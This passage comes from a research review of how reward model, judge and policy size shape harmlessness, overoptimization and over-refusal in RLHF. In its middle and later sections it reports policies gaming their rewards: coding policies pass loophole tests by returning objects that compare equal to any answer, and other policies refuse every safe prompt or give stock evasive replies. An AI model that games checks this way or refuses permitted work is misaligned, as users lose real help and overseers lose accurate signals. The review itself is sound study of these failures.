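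Parameter count alone also did not predict how well a judge would resist overoptimization. With the 0.5B policy, judges of 7B to 8B from three families scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on the same measure. The worst of them, from the OLMo-2 family, did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen2.5 judge. Larger judges did better within each family, though, and that comparison matters most for Anthropic's three sizes. Canale also lists a similar result, in which a 6.9B model overoptimized less than a 1B model under methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

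### Light pressure from rejection sampling, heavy pressure from reinforcement learning

These results may explain why only one of Anthropic's two reward-based methods improved with size. Bai and colleagues use log(N/k) as the KL divergence for keeping the top k of N samples. The rejection sampling models showed the best two of 16 responses, so their KL was log 8, or about 2 nats, and d was about 1.4. Reinforcement learning optimized much further, with KL up to the tens of nats. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per answer to reach even 25 nats.

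The gap between the two illustrative reward models, with β at 0.5 and 0.4, is 0.1 × d log d. At d = 1.4 the gap is 0.05, which would be hard to notice. At d = 5, or 25 nats, it is 0.80. Reward model size should therefore have little visible effect under rejection sampling and a clear one under reinforcement learning, which is the pattern Ganguli and colleagues found.

There is some theory behind the idea that light pressure hides differences between reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in gold reward for a simplified model in which rewards follow a bell curve:

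gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that could serve as an answer to a given prompt. The smaller quantity inside the brackets sets the limit. At 2 nats, K is smaller once pM exceeds about 3.5, which takes only a handful of relevant comparisons. The limit then stays at about two standard deviations, however much more the reward model learns.

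That is only an upper limit, and a poor reward model may fall well short of it. Suppose proxy and gold scores are normally distributed with correlation r. Of 16 responses, the one with the highest proxy score will then have a gold score 1.77r standard deviations above the mean, on average. A reward model with r = 0.8 would therefore raise the gold score by about half a standard deviation more than one with r = 0.5, even without overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law accounts for this effect because its α also depends on reward model size. The illustration with a gap of 0.05 omits it because it uses the reinforcement learning law, in which α is constant.

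So the light-pressure argument also has to assume that Anthropic's 2.7B and 52B reward models were about equally good at ranking ordinary responses. This is plausible, because a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their reward models' accuracy on helpfulness comparisons gives a gain of only about two percentage points between those sizes. Scaling was less predictable when they also trained on the red-teaming data, so the gain for harmlessness could be different. Two points matter little when choosing among 16 responses, but they might matter a good deal over thousands of training steps, as the policy finds the cases where the reward model is wrong.

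It is less certain that reinforcement learning applied so much more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, but that the two methods look much more alike when compared by proxy score. The closest measure to a proxy score in Anthropic's experiment is the harmlessness score, and the 52B reinforcement learning model only matched rejection sampling on it. If it had optimized much harder against a similar reward model, we would expect it to score higher, unless the score had no room left to improve.

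Bai and colleagues also found that crowdworkers rated their best reinforcement learning models about as helpful as best-of-64 sampling, or somewhat more helpful. Best-of-64 is only about 3 nats. They call this comparison very rough because the models came from different stages of the project. A policy whose ratings had already peaked could also have been optimized much further than those ratings suggest.

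Rejection sampling has another advantage over reinforcement learning that is unrelated to overoptimization. It applies the reward model during the attack, to the responses the attacker has provoked, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning has to generalize from its training prompts. If small policies generalize worse, their scores would trail rejection sampling at 2.7B and 13B even with a perfect reward model.

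### Whether Anthropic trained its larger models for longer

If larger reward models tolerate more optimization, we would expect developers to train against them for longer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic write in an appendix that "we train larger models longer with RLHF, because their training is more robust". Ganguli and colleagues say they used the models from that work, so the remark probably applies to the models that the crowdworkers attacked. If it does, part of the rising trend would come from the larger models' extra training.

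The remark supports the explanation less than it first appears to, because Bai and colleagues made it to explain why a measure of gender bias seemed to grow with model size, not as evidence about harmlessness or reward hacking. The measure compared how strongly a model linked 76 occupations with male and female terms. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which inflates this measure much as sampling at a low temperature does. When the researchers lowered the temperature of a model without reinforcement learning to about 0.6, its bias scores were very similar to those of a model trained with it. They thought the trend was a side effect of the training procedure because the larger models had trained for longer. The remark does not give the length of any run.

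"Robust" could also mean two things here: resistant to exploitation or stable in training. Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues use it in the first sense, and they found in their experiments that larger reward models resist exploitation better. But they also report cutting some runs short because training became unstable, and having more trouble stabilizing smaller models. Instability is different from reward hacking, during which the proxy score looks healthy. An unstable run has to stop whether or not the policy has found errors to exploit.

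Bai and colleagues suspected that the instability arose because the comparisons came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models had seen few responses like those of a small policy. If that's right, the problem came from the small size of the policy and would have remained with a 52B reward model. The problem is related to overoptimization, since in both cases the reward model has to score unfamiliar text, but here the text is unfamiliar before any optimization. The robustness experiments in which they describe the instability included models as small as 13 million parameters, so it may have been much milder at 2.7B.

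Larger reward models can be paired with longer training for other reasons too. Coste and colleagues gave the policies trained against their largest proxy 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of the usual 3,000, because those policies improved more slowly. The length of a run is therefore weak evidence of how much optimization pressure it applied, and the KL or proxy score at each reward model size would be more informative.

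Even if the larger models received more optimization pressure, the extra training would account for only part of their advantage. In the example with β at 0.5 and 0.4, stopping the larger reward model's run at the smaller one's peak still achieves 0.27 of the 0.43 gain. Extra training would be the main source of the gain only if β fell much further between 2.7B and 52B, as in the last row of the table.

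## The case that larger policies are better to begin with

In Anthropic's experiment, the policies grew along with the reward models, and larger language models usually write better answers before any reinforcement learning. The strongest version of this argument is that a larger policy starts closer to the behavior developers want, so it needs less optimization and reaches a better result against the same reward model. If so, larger reward models may explain little of the trend in harmlessness. Testing this requires varying the size of the policy while keeping the reward model fixed.

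### What a head start is worth

The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning describes the gold reward gained since training began. Adding the starting policy's own gold reward, s, gives the total:

total gold reward = s + d(α − β log d)

If a larger policy has a higher s but the same α and β, its whole curve moves up and the peak stays at the same d. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5, a small policy that starts at 0 peaks at 1.36, after 7.4 nats. A larger policy that starts at 0.3 peaks at 1.66, also after 7.4 nats, but it passes 1.36 after only about 1.3 nats. A developer who stops there matches the small policy's best result with about a sixth of the KL, and the reward model scores far fewer unfamiliar responses.

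### Gao and colleagues' two policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12M reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model and saw similar results.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less before peaking. It did not overoptimize faster, though the researchers had thought it might, since a stronger policy could be better at finding the reward model's errors. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with nearly identical gaps between proxy and gold reward.

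The 6B policy also had a lower KL than the 1.2B policy after the same number of training steps. This is relevant to Bai and colleagues' remark that they trained larger models for longer. If a larger policy moves more slowly but peaks at the same KL, it needs more steps to get there, even if the reward model is no more robust.

To explain the result, Gao and colleagues suggest treating RLHF as a form of Bayesian inference. The policy that maximizes reward minus λ × KL has a simple form:

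new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/λ)

The starting policy acts as a prior, and the reward model supplies the evidence that updates it. Suppose 30% of a small policy's responses to some prompt are good, compared with 70% of a larger policy's, and the reward model scores good responses 2λ higher than bad ones, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of a good response by e², or about 7.4, for both policies. The small policy goes from 30% to 76% good responses, and the larger one from 70% to 95%. The larger policy also moves less from its starting point, with a KL of 0.19 nats compared with 0.45.

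On this account, a larger policy is better at imitating the human-written answers it learned from before reinforcement learning, but no better at exploiting the reward, and the reward model reweights its responses just as it would a small policy's. The formula assumes a KL penalty, which these runs did not use, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only acted like early stopping, so they treat the two cases as equivalent.

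They describe this part of their study as brief and warn that two policy sizes could easily miss a trend. The two sizes show that a fivefold increase did no harm in this setting, but give little evidence about what a 50-fold increase would do.

### Why a head start does not fit the red-teaming results

Gao and colleagues' result is encouraging for training larger policies, but it doesn't easily explain Anthropic's finding. Anthropic's reinforcement learning models started from the prompted models, which crowdworkers found no harder to attack at 52B than at 2.7B, so s in the formula above was flat. The larger policies finished ahead, so they must have gained more from training, whereas the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment gained less.

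There is some evidence that larger models start out better on easier tests, including Anthropic's earlier ones with a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic researchers also reported in 2023 that models above roughly 22 billion parameters could give less biased answers when told to, an ability they called moral self-correction. Neither advantage appeared when people adapted their attacks over several turns.

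The remaining version of this view, suggested by Howe and colleagues, is that larger policies learn more from the same training. Gao and colleagues looked for a similar effect and concluded that their larger policy did not learn faster. But their reward covered instruction-following in general, and the result could be different for harmlessness.

### One reward model for three sizes of InstructGPT

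OpenAI's InstructGPT models can be used to check whether harmlessness rises with policy size when the reward model stays the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters against a single 6B reward model, which Gao and colleagues later used as their gold model. Every policy trained for 256,000 episodes with the same KL penalty.

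Ouyang and colleagues shared one reward model across policy sizes because it saved computation, training a 175B reward model could be unstable, and a common reward made the effect of policy size easier to see. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models also led to "equally strong" policies. The paper gives no figures for this, but it is weak evidence that a much larger reward model brought no obvious benefit, at least with a KL penalty limiting how far the policy moved.

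They measured toxicity by asking the models to continue 5,000 text snippets, many of them already toxic, and scoring the continuations automatically from 0 to 1. Some prompts added an instruction to be respectful, and others an instruction to be as offensive as possible.

| Instruction in the prompt | Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.231 |
| None | InstructGPT | 0.228 | 0.227 | 0.234 |
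| Be respectful | GPT-3 | 0.211 | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| Be respectful | InstructGPT | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | GPT-3 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.285 |
| Be offensive | InstructGPT | 0.263 | 0.512 | 0.400 |

Toxicity did not fall with size in any row. With no instruction, it was flat across sizes before and after training. When asked to be offensive, the two larger InstructGPT models were far more toxic than the smallest. The InstructGPT rows are for policies that were also trained on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. In a variant without that additional training, toxicity under the offensive instruction rose with each increase in size, from 0.254 to 0.382 to 0.427.

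The likely reason is that the policies weren't rewarded for harmlessness. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. A policy trained on their preferences learns to follow instructions, and a larger one follows an offensive instruction more effectively. These results are evidence against the idea that size makes a policy harmless whatever the reward, but they don't show whether larger policies learn harmlessness better when they are rewarded for it.

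Truthfulness results give this view more support. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions. The original GPT-3 models gave a true and informative answer 19%, 19% and 25% of the time, in order of size. Models trained only to imitate human demonstrations scored 27%, 25% and 27%, and those trained with reinforcement learning, without the extra text practice, scored 52%, 57% and 75%. The policies scored about the same without reinforcement learning but differed widely after it, as in Anthropic's crowdworker results for harmlessness. Every policy here had the same reward model.

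That result depended on the prompt. With another prompt, which instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the share of true and informative answers fell with size, from 79% to 70% to 59%. The 175B policy's answers were still true 94% of the time, so it was apparently declining to answer much more often. As with the offensive instruction, the largest policy seems to have followed the prompt more closely, so whether it looked better than the smaller policies depended on what the prompt asked for.

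The imitation-only models are also only approximations of the models the policies started from, which were trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and on some ordinary text as well.

### Llama 2's smaller models learned from the largest

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta trained chat models of different sizes with the same two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. For the first four rounds of RLHF, Meta ran best-of-n with only the 70B policy, then fine-tuned both that policy and the smaller chat models on the winning answers.

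The 7B policy in Llama 2 imitated answers that a much larger policy had written and a reward model had filtered, so it never had to find good answers itself or withstand heavy optimization against a reward model's errors. If the trend in harmlessness came from small policies exploiting small reward models, this procedure should have removed most of it.

*Do-Not-Answer* (2023), which tests whether chatbots decline requests they should decline, reports that Meta's results showed the 7B chat model to be safer than the 13B, 34B and 70B versions, though it may have been less helpful as a result. In the paper's own comparison of six chatbots, Llama 2 gave the fewest harmful responses, with 3 across 939 requests. With so few failures, a larger model had little room to do better, so similar results across sizes would have been unsurprising. The smallest model being the safest is harder to reconcile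 with the claim that larger policies are more harmless to begin with.

After the fourth round, Touvron and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty of 0.01 for the 7B and 13B policies and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B ones. In the Bayesian formula, halving the penalty λ squares the factor by which the reward multiplies a response's odds. The larger policies were therefore freer to optimize the reward, so from this stage on the comparison varies the KL penalty as well as policy size.

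Harmlessness did not rise with policy size in either family when policies of different sizes shared a reward signal. We would expect this if larger reward models had caused Anthropic's trend, but the evidence is weak because InstructGPT's reward favored helpfulness and Llama 2's small models were trained to imitate a large one. Anthropic ran a better-controlled test by training policies of several sizes against one 52B reward model.

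### Larger policies can exploit a fixed reward just as much

A larger policy's initial advantage is useful only if it survives training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to answer medical questions. They deliberately chose a weak LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The reward was the share of criteria the judge credited. For the gold reward, they used a panel of three much stronger models.

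Every 25 training steps, the study measured the fraction of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. For the 7B policy, this fraction rose from 39% to 65% over training. The 14B and 32B policies also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

All three policies reached similar scores from the weak judge, but the larger ones still earned a higher gold reward. The gap between proxy and gold was therefore smaller for the larger policies, even though the new credit they earned was just as likely to be false. A good explanation is that the larger policies honestly met more of the criteria from the outset, then exploited the judge at the same rate as the small one. Gao and colleagues found similar results with policies about a fifth the size.

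The timing of the peaks follows policy size less closely. Gold reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400 for the 32B policy, which was its last checkpoint. Perhaps larger policies can train for longer before gold reward falls, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each size once and gave the larger policies slightly fewer steps, so the difference could be chance. Replacing the judge with a stronger one made a much clearer difference, and the 7B policy's rate of false credit then stayed between 15% and 21% throughout.

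### When exploiting the reward takes skill

In other experiments, a larger policy did worse on the gold reward because it was better at exploiting the proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied policy network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

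The gold reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size. In one case, the proxy was the average speed of traffic and the gold reward depended on commute times. Small policies let a car merge from an on-ramp, which slowed the highway a little. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its commute.

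These policies learned from the proxy reward alone, without human-written examples to imitate, so larger ones did not start out better, as larger language models do after pretraining. The experiments therefore isolate the other effect of size, greater skill at raising whatever score the training rewards. That skill did not always reduce the gold reward. In the Atari game, larger policies flew better and earned more of both rewards because the proxy happened to agree with the gold reward.

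The same thing can happen to language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on programming problems, using a test suite with three known loopholes as the proxy reward and a complete test suite as the gold reward. One loophole lets a program pass a test without solving the problem by returning an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy tests and less than 10% on the gold tests.

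By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from the 1.5B policy, 48% from the 7B policy and 65% from the 14B policy. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, because hacking was rare until the policy was large enough to recognize the loopholes. They asked each trained model to assess a fixed set of hacked solutions. The 1.5B model clearly explained whether the solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the trick worked in 10% of cases, compared with 62% for the 7B model and 78% for the 14B model.

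The 14B policy started with better coding ability but still overoptimized the proxy. Its gold pass rate reached 49% after about 100 steps and then fell to 12%, while its proxy pass rate rose to 86%. The 1.5B policy hacked at a low rate, but it may have been unable to write a hack that worked, so the low rate is not a sign of good alignment.

Gao and colleagues warned about this situation, in which a policy is strong enough to work out how to cheat its reward. Their larger policy, at 6B, was close in size to Beigi and colleagues' 7B model, but the 7B model was much better at coding, and the loopholes in its reward were exact and repeatable. A reward model's errors are usually less exact, so a policy may have less to gain by reasoning about them. Still, it is risky to assume from a 1.2B and a 6B GPT-3 model that policy size never matters.

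Whether a model cheats also depends on more than its skill. An instruction-trained 8B Llama 3 model was better at explaining the loopholes than any other model in the comparison, at 82%, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues think its earlier safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

### When refusing is the easy way to raise the reward

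Hacking fell as policy size increased in the experiment that most resembles harmlessness training. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer benign questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The models had 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B parameters, and a fixed formula supplied the reward. A 235B-parameter model judged which responses were hacks, counting needless refusals and generic answers but not correct refusals.

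With the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the policy refused, the hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2B policy, 33.2% for the 4B, 19.1% for the 8B and 18.3% for the 32B. A better reward, which also compared the response with a reference answer, lowered these rates to 25.5%, 16.6%, 14.5% and 11.9%. Going from 2B to 32B with the simple reward reduced hacking more than improving the reward at 2B did, and doing both reduced it the most.

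The reward formula may explain why small policies did so badly. A policy earned 3 points for refusing a risky request and lost 3 for answering it. It earned 1.5 for answering a benign request and lost 1.5 for refusing it. If a policy gives a request probability p of being risky, its expected reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training data, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky. A policy that couldn't tell risky requests from benign ones would therefore earn more by refusing everything, while one that could would earn the most by refusing only the risky ones, as the developers wanted.

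In this setting, policies hacked mostly when they weren't capable enough to do the task. A blanket refusal takes less skill than judging each request, whereas stopping a car on the ramp takes more skill than letting it merge. This difference probably explains why increasing policy size helped here but hurt in the coding experiment.

Under the simple reward, even the 32B policy's answers were worse than those of its own starting policy in 54.9% of comparisons. The average loss was 0.64 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.98 at 2B. The reward did not depend on what an answer said and subtracted 0.01 points per word, so a six-word answer to a benign question earned about 1.5 points and a 100-word answer about 0.6. Even a policy that judged every request correctly therefore had an incentive to give shorter and less useful answers, and the 32B policy had more quality to lose because it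 started out better.

The benefit of size also shrank or disappeared when the reward was extreme. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues trained 2B, 4B and 8B models with a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and penalized most other responses. With one training algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. It stayed at 67% to 68% with a second algorithm and between 48% and 53% with a third.

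The way size helped in this experiment would have worked against the trend Anthropic found. Ganguli and colleagues' harmlessness score measured only how harmful the assistant's worst response was, so a small policy that refused everything would have scored very well. The 2.7B policy scored worse than the 52B one, so it was giving harmful answers where it should have refused. Yao and colleagues' hacking rate doesn't count such answers, so its fall with size is not evidence that larger policies learn to refuse dangerous requests more reliably.

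## The case that harmlessness is too easy to optimize for reward model size to matter

A policy can score well on dangerous requests just by refusing them, and refusal is quick to learn. If harmlessness takes nothing more, the harmlessness score reaches its ceiling long before the policy has changed enough to exploit a small reward model's errors, so a larger reward model adds little. Bai and colleagues made the argument about refusal after seeing how high their policies scored on red-teaming prompts. They wrote that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score. The policy only has to recognize a harmful request to give that reply, which should be easier to learn than being helpful.

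### How little optimization refusal needs

Suppose the starting policy refuses a particular dangerous request 20% of the time. A policy that always refuses it, using the same refusals in the same proportions, has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log 5, or about 1.6 nats, on that request. If the starting policy refuses only 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats. At the 20% rate, 16 samples would include at least one refusal 97% of the time, which could be why rejection sampling already worked so well for Anthropic's smallest model.

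The two made-up reward models from earlier, with β at 0.5 and 0.4, differ in gold reward by only 0.03 at 1.6 nats and 0.16 at 4.6 nats, compared with 0.80 at 25 nats. If learning to refuse were the whole task, a small reward model would do almost as well as a large one. Reinforcement learning doesn't learn to refuse with the minimum KL, so real runs use more than 1.6 or 4.6 nats, but most of the gain in harmlessness could still come early.

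Bai and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a 52B policy against a 52B reward model. At intervals during training, they had the policy answer held-out helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and compared the reward model's scores for these answers with its scores for the responses in the comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores stayed within the range of the data, but its harmlessness scores ended up in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and probably underoptimized helpfulness, and they expected the policy to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

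Many policies from that early stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy or other professional help.

These results only partly support the view that harmlessness saturates. The reward model was the largest Anthropic used, so the problem can't have come from using too small a reward model. But a score on the upper tail also means that the policy had reached responses where the reward model was extrapolating, so training did test its robustness. A measure of harm doesn't detect the kind of errors this exposed. Advice to see a therapist is harmless, and the harmlessness score in Anthropic's red-teaming experiment would not have penalized it.

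### Why the comparisons rewarded evasion

Anthropic's method of collecting comparisons explains much of this behavior. Red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so by the second or third turn the assistant had usually already said something bad. In the helpfulness conversations, workers continued from the better response, which moved those conversations in the opposite direction.

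A reward model can learn from the red-teaming comparisons that a flat refusal is better than instructions for a bomb. It has little chance to learn that a thoughtful refusal is better than a flat one because, as Bai and colleagues put it, beyond the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might be like. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a policy that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. A larger reward model would still lack the comparisons it needs to prefer such a policy.

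The researchers collected the data this way partly to explore how badly the models could behave, and partly because some workers in early versions of the experiment found it confusing to provoke bad behavior while also choosing the least harmful response, and made mistakes as a result. As a partial fix, the researchers used a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

### Overtraining on harmlessness

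Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's choices. For each pair of responses to a red-teaming prompt, the model picked the one that better fit a written principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. They also trained policies using human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

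This time, the researchers asked workers comparing two models to prefer the less evasive response if both were equally harmless. By this standard, the harmlessness ratings of the policy trained on human labels fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive on red-teaming prompts. The same kind of policy continued to become less harmful on another measure, in which a fine-tuned model predicted how harmful each response was on a scale from 0 to 4. Whether harmlessness peaked and declined therefore depended on whether the gold reward penalized evasion.

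The policies trained on AI labels were almost never evasive, but they could also be overtrained. Some became too harsh in response to harmful prompts, while others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then told the user they were valued exactly as they were.

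Several changes to the labels, none of which made the reward model larger, seemed to help. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and varied the principle from one comparison to the next. When the labeling model reasoned in writing first, they also limited its confidence in either response to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

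*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) shows most directly that harmlessness can saturate early. Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5B model that reasons in writing before it answers. On harmful prompts, the model earned one reward for a safe final answer and another for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, on the theory that thinking through a bad interpretation helps a model tell dangerous requests from innocent ones. An automated moderation classifier supplied both rewards. On ordinary prompts, the model earned a reward for helpfulness.

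When the two rewards for harmful prompts, one for safe answers and one for harmful reasoning, both applied to the whole response, answer safety leveled off early in training. The reasoning kept growing more harmful, and this spread to ordinary prompts, where the answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar say this worsened over-refusal. The experiment is good evidence that answer safety saturates early, but not that optimizing it for too long causes over-refusal, because the reward that training kept pushing up was the one for harmful reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved the problem. Kim and Kumar did not vary the size of the classifier.

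Their classifier's safety reward can't exceed 1, and a plain refusal already scores close to that. An ordinary reward model's score has no fixed maximum, so a policy can keep raising it with more and more exaggerated responses even after it stops giving harmful ones. This may be why harmlessness training against a reward model tends to end in stock phrases and unwanted advice.

### Finished models differ more in over-refusal than in harm

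If harmlessness is easy to optimize, many finished models should already be almost as harmless as they can get and should differ mainly in how many safe requests they refuse. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found roughly this pattern in 21 open-weight models. On a prompt set with many safe requests that look dangerous, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the safe requests, while several almost never complied with the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of safe prompts and giving unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones.

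Saturation was not universal, though. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful prompts. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the safe prompts but still answered 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely. Across all 21 models, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of refusing safe prompts were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). The prompts were also fixed in advance, and a person who adapts the attack over several turns is harder to withstand. The two LLM judges differed considerably in their verdicts on harmful compliance, while verdicts on over-refusal were stable.

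### Learning when to refuse

The reward model also has to tell which requests deserve a refusal, and its size could matter for that even if refusing is easy.

Bai and colleagues tested how well reward models learn both standards. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored well below the 50% expected by chance on the other kind, so they had learned something that was backward for those prompts.

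Larger reward models lost less accuracy when the mix of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons was lopsided. The researchers also raised the weight of the red-teaming comparisons in training from 1 to 10 while keeping the data the same. This lowered the 13M reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the 52B model's by only 1.5%. The researchers suggest that a reward model first identifies the kind of request, then scores the response by the standard for that kind, and that larger models may be better at the first step.

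These two sizes are 4,000-fold apart, while Anthropic's red-teaming experiment covered only a 19-fold range. If the loss shrinks steadily with the logarithm of size, a 2.7B reward model would lose about 3.6%, roughly two points more than the 52B one. This difference is modest, and it comes from fixed comparisons rather than from training a policy. But a policy that meets the same kind of error thousands of times in training can learn to depend on it.

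A small error in the data can have a large effect on a policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an OpenAI policy, trained with human safety comparisons, that refused every safe prompt in the test set and got a perfect score for safety. Those comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. But for prompts that deserved an answer, only a third of the examples included a refusal that annotators had marked down, and the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the poorer responses to each of these prompts with a refusal. Their main runs used reward models about the size of GPT-4, so a lack of parameters probably didn't cause the problem.

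Even the corrected policy was too cautious. Human evaluators found no unsafe answers from it, but it refused 15.3% of safe prompts. A policy trained only to be helpful refused 1.9% of them and gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time.

The saturation view can use the tension between the two goals to explain why Anthropic's 2.7B and 13B policies were easier to attack than its 52B one. A small reward model that confuses the two kinds of request will err toward refusing or helping, depending on the balance of its training data. In OpenAI's first run, the data favored refusal. The main dataset for Anthropic's early models had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming, so a small reward model might favor helping with requests that should be refused. Reward model size would then affect harmlessness even without reward hacking, because small reward models are worse at telling requests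 apart. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's small models should also over-refuse less, which its harmlessness score could not detect.

### Varying the size of the judge at OpenAI

Mu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of size in safety training. They varied the size of an LLM judge that adds to the reward, and kept the policy and the reward model the same.

Their method reduces the rules for a good response to yes-or-no statements, such as whether the response contains a short apology, criticizes the user or provides unsafe content. The judge gives the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of the results goes into the reward:

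total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. N is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers adjusted the weights using about 6,700 prompts, each with four synthetic responses of known quality, so that better responses would outscore worse ones by at least one point.

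The reward model was trained only on helpfulness comparisons. On requests that called for refusal, it didn't distinguish between a perfect refusal, a clumsy one and a harmful answer, so nearly all of the preference for safety had to come from the judge. The largest of the four judges was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the other three took about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of the computation used to train it.

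The table shows how accurately each judge assessed the yes-or-no statements and how often the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

| | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on the statements | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Ranking errors, requests to refuse | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ranking errors, self-harm requests to decline with sympathy | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
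| Ranking errors, requests to answer | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Even the smallest judge was fairly reliable when the right response was a plain refusal. It did far worse when the right response was to help, and the gap between small and large judges was widest there. The smallest judge's 5.2% error rate is surprisingly low given that its answers were mostly wrong. This is likely because the weights were set after the judge answered, and a judge that is consistently wrong about a statement is still useful if its answer gets a negative weight.

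The policies trained with these judges followed the same pattern. As the judge grew, safety stayed about constant and over-refusal fell. Mu and colleagues think small judges mainly encouraged the policy to refuse. Refusal style was good with the smallest judges, worse with the middle ones, and good again with the largest. Only the largest judge produced a policy that wrote good refusals and rarely refused unnecessarily.

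This is strong support for the claim that judge size hardly affects harmlessness, and equally strong support for the claim that it affects over-refusal. There are some reasons not to apply it directly to Anthropic's experiment:

- **The policy had a head start.** It had already learned from model-written examples of ideal responses. After that stage and before reinforcement learning, a policy of this size was safe about 90% of the time and answered safe prompts about 90% of the time, so a better judge had limited room to improve safety.
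- **The judge did not have to classify requests.** An automated system had already marked each training prompt as one to refuse or answer, and the reward applied the matching rules. An ordinary reward model has to infer this for itself, which is probably the part of the task where size helps most.
- **The largest judge graded the results.** The researchers checked its accuracy against their own labels, but it may share errors with the judges used in training.

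Safety did rise when the policy saw more safety prompts in training, with a slight rise in over-refusal. Changing the ratio of requests to refuse to requests to answer traded safety off against over-refusal. In this setting, the developers could make the policy about as safe as they liked by changing the training mix, and the quality of the judge determined how much helpfulness they gave up.

### Google's test of the labeler

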